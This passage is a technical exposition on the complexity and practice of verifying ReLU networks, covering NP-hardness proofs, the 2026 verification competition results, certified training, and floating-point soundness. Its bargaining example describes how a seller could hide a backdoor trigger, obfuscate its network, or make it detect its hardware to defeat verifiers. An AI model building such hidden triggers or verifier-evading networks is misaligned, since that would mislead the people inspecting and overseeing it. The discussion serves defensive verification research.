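Katz and colleagues knew that fractional inputs were a problem, so they added a check to each input $x$. The check computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ for a small number $\varepsilon$ and requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They believed that only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that $x = 2\varepsilon$ gives 0 and also passes. So does every other input between 0 and 1, including 1/2.

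Their repaired check computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is the distance from $x$ to 1/2, minus 1/2. It equals 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so requiring a result of 0 leaves only genuine truth values. Katz and colleagues fixed the same problem in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper. The theorem itself was never in serious doubt. Wurm's network doesn't need a separate check, because a literal's score drops to 0 as its input approaches 1/2.

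### Why a violation always has a short certificate

NP-completeness also requires every violation to have a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the violating input. But inputs are real numbers, and their proof didn't limit how many digits such an input might need, so it might be too long to check quickly.

Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active units as the certificate. It is always short because it takes one bit per unit. Given the list, a linear program either finds a violating input or shows that this combination of units has none. For example, the claim that the two-unit agent's score stays below 0.9 is false. When the certificate lists both units as active, the score is $2x_1 - 1$, and the linear program can return the input (1, 0.5), where the score is 1.

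The original argument can be repaired too. Sälzer and Lange (2022) do this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, using the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that doesn't take many more digits to write than the program itself. So whenever a property fails, it fails at some input of manageable length.

This proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. A network with $k$ units has at most $2^k$ combinations, each with its own linear program, so the problem takes polynomial time if $k$ has a fixed limit. Only units that are unstable over the region add combinations. At a millisecond per program, trying every combination would take about 12 days for 30 unstable units and about 37 million years for 60. Branch and bound is usually much faster because it settles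 many combinations at once, but if P and NP differ, it can't always run in polynomial time. Wurm notes that guessing which units are active and then solving a linear program is the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem's other cases cover properties that are probably even harder to check, such as the absence of a hidden trigger.

### How simple a hard network can be

Researchers have tried restricting the networks in many ways, but most of these restrictions don't remove the difficulty. This suggests that it doesn't come from an unusual feature of Wurm's construction.

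Hard networks don't need to be deep. Sälzer and Lange encode 3-SAT in a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$y = \sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| - \sum_C \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_C),$$

where two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The term $s_C$ adds up the literals of clause $C$, counting $x$ for a variable and $1 - x$ for its negation. With $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most $n/2$ and gets there only if every input is 0 or 1. Each false clause then subtracts 1. So $y$ reaches $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard if all weights and constants come from a set of just three values, namely zero, one positive number and one negative number. That proof uses eight layers.

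A small input region doesn't guarantee an easy problem either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any region that contains a box, however tiny. The reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. The question is whether one can divide the points into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight, which is NP-complete. The network has one input per point and computes

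$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

If one group's inputs are 1 and the other's are 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. Conversely, a positive output at any input implies that some division has a positive total. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if any input gives a positive output, there are inputs as close to the origin as we like that do too. Changing the constants moves this behavior from the origin to the center of any chosen box. Shrinking a box usually makes more units stable, but in this network every unit switches between active and inactive at the center, so none is stable in any box around it.

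Exact checking remains NP-hard for narrow networks if they can be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves NP-completeness for networks four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes a whole assignment as that input, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "a true, b false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, or 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. With these digits, no valid input lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network's output for the first digit can rise gradually from 1 to 3 across this gap. With ordinary binary digits, that output would have to jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, and ReLU networks can't compute a jump. The network reads one digit at a time and checks the clauses one after another, so its depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

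Most numbers between 0 and 1 aren't valid codes, so the proof has to exclude them, just as fractions had to be excluded earlier. It uses a subnetwork two units wide whose output, after $n$ repetitions, is zero only very close to the $2^n$ valid numbers. The proof needs a fourth unit per layer to carry this output forward. If inputs are restricted to valid codes, checking is already NP-complete at width 3. Networks of width 1 are easy to check because their output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Whether checking is NP-hard at widths 2 and 3 is still an open question when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

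This result assumes exact arithmetic. Packing 300 variables into one number takes 600 binary digits. A standard double-precision number holds 53, enough for about 26 variables, so a network running on ordinary hardware couldn't use this encoding for much larger problems. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves a version that allows for some error. The verifier only has to distinguish networks where some input brings the output within $\delta$ of a forbidden region from networks where every input keeps it more than $2\delta$ away. This problem is NP-complete at width 6, for smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid as well as for ReLU.

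Limiting both the depth and the number of inputs does help. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that lists every region on which the network is linear and solves a linear program on each. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units, this takes time proportional to $n^{hd}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem. If the seller's network has three inputs (price, rounds left and stock) and one hidden layer of 100 units, there are at most 166,751 regions, far fewer than $2^{100}$, and a laptop can easily check them all. But with two hidden layers the bound rises to about $100^6$, or a trillion, and an image has thousands of inputs, which makes the exponent far larger.

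Froese and colleagues also give evidence that no algorithm can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### Settling for less than an exact answer

A buyer may not need the exact maximum of the seller's score. NP-hardness would matter much less if a rough estimate were always easy to compute.

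Froese and colleagues discuss a result showing that estimating the maximum within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. The networks in the proof have a positive maximum if the original problem has a solution, and a maximum of zero or less if it doesn't. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a thousand would still show whether the maximum is positive, and therefore whether the original problem has a solution. This argument depends on the threshold being exactly zero, and a buyer might reasonably object that a maximum of 0.0001 is as good as zero for its purposes.

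Wurm's clause-counting network is more convincing on this point. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. For a formula with $m$ clauses, it is therefore still NP-hard to decide whether the largest output of Wurm's network is $m$ or at most $0.9m$. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* extends this kind of result to networks of width 4.

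*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether networks are hard to check only when their weights have precisely chosen values, in which case a little random noise would make them easy. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which can be extremely slow on specially built examples but runs fast on average after small random changes to the numbers. In the paper's setting, an adversary picks a network, and then every weight and constant receives independent random noise.

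If randomized algorithms can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time, then no sound and complete verifier has an average running time that is polynomial for every network the adversary might pick. This assumption is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ. The result already holds with noise of standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs to each hidden unit.

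The proof works because the gap between the two possible answers grows with the network. Soltanalian uses four ReLU units per clause, and the network's largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. By Håstad's theorem, it is hard to tell whether this output is $m/3$ or at most $0.9m/3$. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about $0.009m$ on average, whatever the input, so it rarely changes the answer. The chance that it does is below 0.04 percent with 64 clauses and shrinks exponentially as the formula grows. A constant gap would have been too small compared with the combined noise in thousands of weights.

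So even if the buyer insists on tiny random changes to the weights of the seller's network, the network may still be hard to verify. The theorem doesn't cover larger noise. Soltanalian also stresses that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can't help a particular verifier.

### From "NP-hard" to "cannot be checked"

Even if P and NP differ, the NP-hardness of exact checking does not imply that large networks can't be checked from their weights.

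NP-hardness concerns the worst network of each size, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to check. Many networks trained for ordinary tasks are much easier than the worst case. The proof of the "strong right" rule for ACAS Xu, for example, needed only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. There is no reason to expect training on flight data to produce a network that encodes a difficult formula.

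The theorems also apply only to verifiers that must always reach a verdict. Interval bounds, for example, are fast and sound (they never prove a false property), but they can return "unknown". If P and NP differ, every sound verifier that runs in polynomial time must return "unknown" on some questions, though these may not be questions anyone cares about. And if the property is false, a lucky guess or an attack may find a counterexample in seconds.

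These points are most reassuring when nobody is trying to make the network hard to check, as when an aircraft manufacturer wants its own controller to pass. A seller may benefit if the buyer can't understand the network, and it chooses the network knowing that the buyer will inspect it.

Suppose the seller's owner wants a secret way to back out of deals. The owner adds Wurm's network for some formula to an ordinary negotiating network. The added network takes the optional clauses of the draft contract as inputs, encoded as zeros and ones. A final unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(M - (m - 1))$ and adds the result, multiplied by a large weight, to the score for "walk away". This unit stays at 0 unless the inputs round to a solution of the formula, so the seller otherwise behaves normally. To prove that the seller never backs out this way, the buyer has to prove that the formula has no solution.

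The owner still has to find a formula that is hard in practice. NP-hardness implies only that hard formulas exist if P ≠ NP, not which formulas are hard. Cryptography offers more specific candidates. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short secret key into a longer string that no fast program can tell from a random one. The owner can write a formula that is true exactly when its inputs encode a key that generates a given string. If the owner made the string from a key, the owner knows a solution, whereas if the string is truly random, there is almost certainly no solution. A buyer who could tell these cases apart would have broken the generator. This argument assumes that secure generators exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but much of modern cryptography already relies on it.

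Wurm makes the same distinction between worst-case and cryptographic results, and mentions a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that hides a trigger in a network so well that no efficient program can tell the network from an honestly trained one. The seller's trick above is much cruder, because the buyer would notice a large block of units with no obvious purpose, even if they couldn't work out when those units become active.

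Even though exact checking is NP-hard, the buyer can still refuse any seller whose promise the buyer's verifier can't prove within an hour. The seller's freedom to choose its network then helps the buyer, because a seller who wants the deal can pick a network with few unstable units or train one to be easy to verify. But the buyer will lose deals with some honest sellers whose networks are good but too complicated to verify in time.

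## What current verifiers prove, and on which networks

A buyer who accepts only promises its verifier can prove needs to know how many good networks this rules out. The best evidence comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where research teams have run their verifiers on a shared set of queries every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report the July 2026 results.

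### The 2026 competition

Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers propose sets of related queries, called benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on which to include in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven for the year before. The organizers ran the tools on rented machines of about the same cost, and ten teams chose one with a single graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per query.

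A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct results. There is no bonus for speed. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. These are the five highest scores in the main track:

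| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation, tunable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit it with the four competitions before that. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write the program.

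The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries, or 94 percent. This figure depends on the choice of queries. Nearly a third of the queries come from one benchmark about two tiny sentence classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without that benchmark, its rate is 91 percent. Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be, because their designers removed every query that a fast method could prove.

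Ladner and colleagues also include a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching. It settled 46 percent of the queries, but only 544 of those results were proofs. Most proofs therefore seem to need branch and bound, although attacks alone find most counterexamples.

### Network sizes and success rates

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks. Lattice networks are synthetic networks with two inputs and a special structure. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. VGG-16 is a well-known classifier for full-size photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them using attention, a mechanism also used in language models.

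| Networks | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
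| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark since 2017. The benchmark consists of the ten original questions about the 45 networks of 300 units, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them. Reluplex needed more than five hours to prove the "strong right" rule, while PyRAT took about three seconds. Reluplex also ran out of time on the rule that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to that rule in 0.4 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

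If the seller's network is about this size and its only inputs are the price, the rounds left and the stock, the buyer can reasonably expect a verifier to prove or disprove a promise such as "accepts every offer of 80 or more" within seconds or minutes.

In the rest of the table, the results don't track network size. VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 queries and left more than a third of the transformer queries unresolved. The difference comes mostly from the properties being checked. The transformer queries allow each of an image's 3,072 color values to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The VGG-16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes a little, nearly every unit in the network stays stable, so the network is close to a single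 linear formula over the region, however many weights it has.

The solving times fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of the VGG-16 queries in 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and no other tool proved any of them. Ladner and colleagues don't list the number of varying pixels for each query, so it isn't clear whether the slow queries were the ones in which every pixel varied. The result covers only 18 boxes around particular photographs, so it doesn't verify VGG-16 as a whole.

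The transformers are also harder to verify than other networks of similar size. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier needs relaxations for products as well as for ReLUs, and the relaxations for products tend to be looser. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the networks by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The resulting classifiers label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly on a ten-class task.

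The largest lattice network has 67 million weights, most of them zero, but only two inputs. PyRAT settled every query about the lattice networks in less than 20 seconds. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, although they are far smaller than VGG-16. Their units output only +1 or −1, and the queries allow changes of up to 15 brightness steps, so most of the properties were false.

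Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One benchmark uses ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that more of its units are unstable but every output stays the same. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of its queries, while PyRAT settled 94. A seller could use such a program to make its network harder to check without changing the network's decisions. The buyer could respond by asking for a simpler version.

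The number of weights is also a poor guide to memory use. α,β-CROWN tunes separate slopes for each unit, and during branch and bound it does this for a large batch of cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes, rather than the weights, fill the graphics processor's memory. They tried two ways of spreading a network over two processors, neither of which splits up the slopes. In the first, each processor stores half of every layer's weights and fetches the other half only when it needs them. This reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 percent and left the bounds identical to the last bit. The second method also divides the calculation, which halved peak memory on a network with one hidden layer. On deeper networks, it had to fall back on interval bounds for some layers. In a test with a six-layer network, the final bounds shifted by as much as 792, which left them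 sound but far too loose to prove much.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

The methods described so far take the network as fixed. *Certified training* trains the network partly to make its properties easier to prove, and it accounts for much of the progress in verifying image classifiers.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Certified training tries to reduce the largest error anywhere in a box around each example. Nobody can compute that largest error quickly, but there are fast ways to estimate it from both sides. An attack finds a bad input in the box, which gives a lower estimate. Interval bounds give an upper estimate. One current method, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average of the two,

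$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives a network that is easier to verify. It also restricts the network more, because interval bounds stay tight only if the weights don't amplify small changes much from one layer to the next.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Standard accuracy* is the share of images the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the verifier also proved the classification stays correct throughout the box. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200.

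| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

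Training for certified robustness lowers accuracy substantially. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. The normal network trained for a radius of 2/255 gets 83.54 percent right, and the verifier could certify only 66.04 percent at that radius. The network trained for 8/255, a change that people would barely notice, misclassifies more than 40 percent of unmodified images.

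The verifier's limits also distort these figures. In the first two rows, the wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the normal one. However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33 percent of the wide network's images. If the network is robust on all of them, its true robust accuracy is 74.61 percent, against at most 72.62 percent for the normal network. The wide network may well be more robust, but this is currently unknown.

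Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time in total. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck for this research, since a more robust network is of limited use if proving its robustness takes too long. For the competition, he selected 60 queries from this set, favoring the hard ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

A seller faces the same tradeoff, since a network trained to be easy to verify may negotiate worse. The drop in performance is probably smaller for a policy with three inputs than for an image classifier with thousands, though these benchmarks don't test that.

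### Whether a reported proof is right

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The competition can catch only some of them, because the organizers don't know the right answer to most queries in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it to check it. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

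This makes one of the 2026 results hard to interpret. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, in about a second each, and received full marks, while the overall winner produced 123 proofs. ACT may have a much better method, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof was unlikely to be exposed. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The proofs that only ACT reported are therefore doubtful until someone confirms them.

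Another tool, SobolBox, tests networks thoroughly but doesn't attempt proofs. It samples many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The organizers still counted 204 of them as correct proofs, because the answers matched and nobody inspects the reasoning.

Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. Their totals range from 1 for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for a new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug for many invalid counterexamples. The totals count both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. An invalid counterexample does little harm because the buyer can detect it by running the network on it, but a false proof is dangerous because the buyer has no such easy check.

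Two benchmarks test for mistakes more directly. The first consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, encoded as ReLU networks much as in the proof of NP-hardness. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and ordinary satisfiability solvers easily handle random formulas of that size. The second, SoundnessBench, contains networks with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT only 7. PyRAT gave no verdict on the ones it missed, as a sound tool should. α,β-CROWN's single penalty also came from this benchmark, apparently for an invalid counterexample, since no tool settled that query.

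### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after each step, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network even if the verifier has no bugs. Rounding also means that the order of the steps can change the result. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a layer's terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

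Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of exact arithmetic, despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network produces, on a machine whose order of operations may vary from run to run. The paper proves that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. It also presents networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the precision and order of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on these networks.

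If a network was trained honestly, proving a margin, such as that "accept" always scores at least 0.01 higher than any other action, is usually enough to protect against rounding differences. A margin gives much less protection against a seller who designs the network to turn a rounding difference into a large change in output. To guard against that, the buyer would also need to know exactly which hardware and software the seller will use, and would need a verifier that models them. Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of verification is significantly harder computationally.

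The competition's stricter rules on counterexamples address a milder version of the problem. The organizers now run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the input lies exactly within the allowed region but the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the organizers can't use its answer to penalize a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers in such cases.

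### Proofs that others can check

The buyer wouldn't have to trust the verifier at all if it wrote down its proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. The case table for the two-unit agent was nearly such a proof. The claim was that the defection score $y$ stays below 1.25. In the case where only the first unit is active, $y = x_1 - x_2$, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$x_1 - x_2 \ge 1.25, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0.$$

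Adding the last two inequalities gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, which contradicts the first. When both units are active, $y = 2x_1 - 1$, and doubling $x_1 \le 1$ gives $y \le 1$. The proof for each case is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

A proof checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover the whole region. It can be a short program that uses exact fractions, so it rejects false proofs even when they come from bugs or rounding errors in the verifier. Its result also wouldn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, which is a reasonable concern with a tool like Vibecheck.

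Such a proof can be very long, since it needs an entry for every case that the verifier closed. Reluplex's proof of the "strong right" rule would have had about 59,000 entries. A computer can check that many easily, but harder queries can need far more. The 2026 competition didn't require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues call them a long-term goal and cite several recent methods for producing them, one of them by NeuralSAT's developers.

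Checkable proofs would also let a network's seller, rather than its buyer, search for the proof. The seller knows the network and has a reason to get the deal approved, so it could run the search for weeks and deliver the proof with the weights. The buyer would need to run only the checker, but would still have to confirm that the property is the one it cares about and that the seller's machine computes what the proof assumes.

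## Comparisons between inputs, hidden triggers and altered weights

The proofs described so far show that the output meets a condition at each input separately. Comparisons between inputs and searches for triggers don't fit this form. Wurm sorts such properties by their *quantifiers*, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Their order largely determines how hard a property is to check.

### "For every" and "there is"

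The promise "for every offer of 80 or more, the seller accepts" has one quantifier, and a single rejected offer in that range refutes it. A claim about every pair of offers repeats the quantifier, but this changes little. A single violating pair refutes the claim, and the buyer can confirm the violation by running the network twice, once on each offer.

Mixing the two quantifiers makes a bigger difference. Compare these claims:

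- In every situation, there is a price that the seller accepts.
- There is a price that the seller accepts in every situation.

The claim that the seller accepts some single price in every situation is stronger and harder to settle. To confirm that 140 is such a price, the buyer has to show that the seller accepts it in every situation, which is itself a verification problem. Refuting the claim is no easier, because the buyer needs to find, for each possible price, a situation in which the seller refuses it. As far as anyone knows, neither answer always has a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

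Complexity theorists arrange such problems in the *polynomial hierarchy*. The first level consists of NP, whose problems have one block of "there is", and co-NP, whose problems have one block of "for every". Problems with two alternating blocks belong to the second level, and each further alternation adds a level. Most theorists believe that every level contains harder problems than the one below. If two neighboring levels were equal, all higher levels would equal them too.

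Sontag's 1985 theorem gives the upper bounds in Wurm's classification. A few linear conditions describe each ReLU unit, so a property with $k$ alternating blocks of quantifiers over inputs lies no higher than level $k$ of the polynomial hierarchy. Showing that a property is also among the hardest problems at its level takes a separate proof, and Wurm leaves this open for some properties.

### Four comparisons

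Four comparisons that matter in bargaining need only "for every":

| Property | Condition | Example for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of two networks | For every input, both networks give the same output | The compressed network on the seller's server answers exactly like the one the buyer inspected |
| Monotonicity | For every two inputs that differ in one number, the larger number gives an output at least as high | A higher offer never lowers the score for "accept" |
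| Independence from a secret input | For every two inputs with the same public part, the outputs are the same | The counteroffer doesn't depend on the seller's estimate of the buyer's budget |
| Counterfactual fairness | For every input, flipping a protected attribute leaves the decision unchanged | The seller makes the same decision for a foreign buyer as for a domestic one |

All four are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, the same as an ordinary promise about one decision. Wurm's hardness proofs reuse the 3-SAT network.

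Suppose the seller's network computes the counteroffer

$$c(p, b) = 60 + 0.5p + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 150),$$

where $p$ is the buyer's offer, from 0 to 100, and $b$ is the seller's estimate of the buyer's budget, from 100 to 200. The buyer wants to know whether $b$ affects the counteroffer. Wurm's method makes two copies of the network and gives both the longer input $(p, b, b')$. One copy reads $p$ and $b$ and ignores $b'$, while the other reads $p$ and $b'$ and ignores $b$. The counteroffer is independent of the budget exactly when the two copies are equivalent, so any program that checks equivalence can answer the question.

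The copies differ at (80, 120, 200), where one returns 100 and the other 110, so the seller's counteroffer is 10 higher for a buyer estimated to be rich. If the estimate never exceeded 150, the ReLU unit would stay inactive in both copies and the estimate would not affect the counteroffer.

*CertiFair* (2022) uses a similar pair of copies to check fairness with standard verifiers. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes the general method, self-composition, which works for any property that relates two runs of a network.

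A verifier that bounds the two copies separately can lose a lot of precision. In the example, each counteroffer lies between 60 and 120, so interval bounds allow the copies to differ by as much as 60. Linear formulas give the true limit of 10, because the shared term $0.5p$ cancels. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) reason directly about the differences between two networks to avoid the same loss of precision.

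Such comparisons have become more practical since Katz and colleagues' early attempts. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) cites later work that checked robustness and fairness over whole input spaces. It suggests that these checks are feasible because trained networks, in practice, use only some of the possible combinations of active and inactive units.

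### When the exact property is the wrong one

Exact independence from a secret is usually too strict a requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, training will probably leave some small dependence on it. If the 0.2 in the counteroffer were 0.0001, the budget estimate would move the price by at most half a cent, but exact independence would still fail.

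The buyer can instead allow a difference of up to, say, one dollar between any two counteroffers to the same bid. This condition still uses only "for every", so it stays in co-NP. Wurm's tolerant version compares whole groups. For every buyer in one group, some buyer in the other must get nearly the same output, and vice versa. This puts it one level higher, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Wurm conjectures that it is complete there. The condition prevents an observer from telling the groups apart by the range of their outputs, but the seller could still quote a foreign buyer 110 and a domestic buyer 100 for the same bid, as long as another domestic buyer gets a quote near 110 and another foreign buyer gets one near 100.

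Monotonicity can be too strict as well. Suppose the seller accepts an offer $p$ whenever

$$s(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - 79) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 150)$$

is at least 1. The score rises to 71 at an offer of 150 and then falls, perhaps because very high offers looked like fraud in the training data. At 200 it is still 21. So for offers up to 200 the score isn't monotone, but a higher offer never turns an acceptance into a refusal, which is what the buyer cares about.

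Regulators require monotonicity in some areas, such as credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A designer can avoid the hard check by building a network that has to be monotone. If every weight on every path from the price to the "accept" score is zero or positive, the score can't fall as the price rises. The buyer can confirm this by reading the signs of the weights.

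The formal condition for fairness may be too weak because it only compares inputs that differ only in the protected attribute. A seller that ignores nationality but charges more for payments in a foreign currency passes the check, even though currency can indicate nationality.

The seller also has a privacy concern, because its answers may reveal its private inputs. In the example, a buyer who bids 80 and receives a counteroffer of 110 can infer that the seller's budget estimate is exactly 200, whereas a counteroffer of 100 reveals only that the estimate is at most 150. Wurm formalizes this by asking whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie within a stated distance of one another. Deciding this is also co-NP-complete, and existing verifiers can check it using two copies of the network.

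### Searching for a trigger

Wurm defines trigger detection as the problem of deciding, given some input positions and a target output, whether some pattern of values at those positions makes the network give that output regardless of the rest of the input. For an image classifier, the pattern might be a small patch of fixed pixels. For the seller, it might be a combination of optional contract clauses that makes the network walk away whatever the price, stock and deadline.

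This problem has the form "there is ... for every", and Wurm proves that it is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, when each position takes values from a fixed finite set. It belongs to this class because one can guess a pattern and check it with an ordinary verifier. For the lower bound, Wurm splits the variables of a 3-SAT formula between the pattern and the rest of the input. A trigger then exists exactly when some assignment to the pattern's variables leaves the formula with no solution.

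Choosing a defense has the same structure. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers whether a modification within a size budget can prevent a system from leaking on any prompt while preserving a list of harmless outputs. This problem is complete for the same class.

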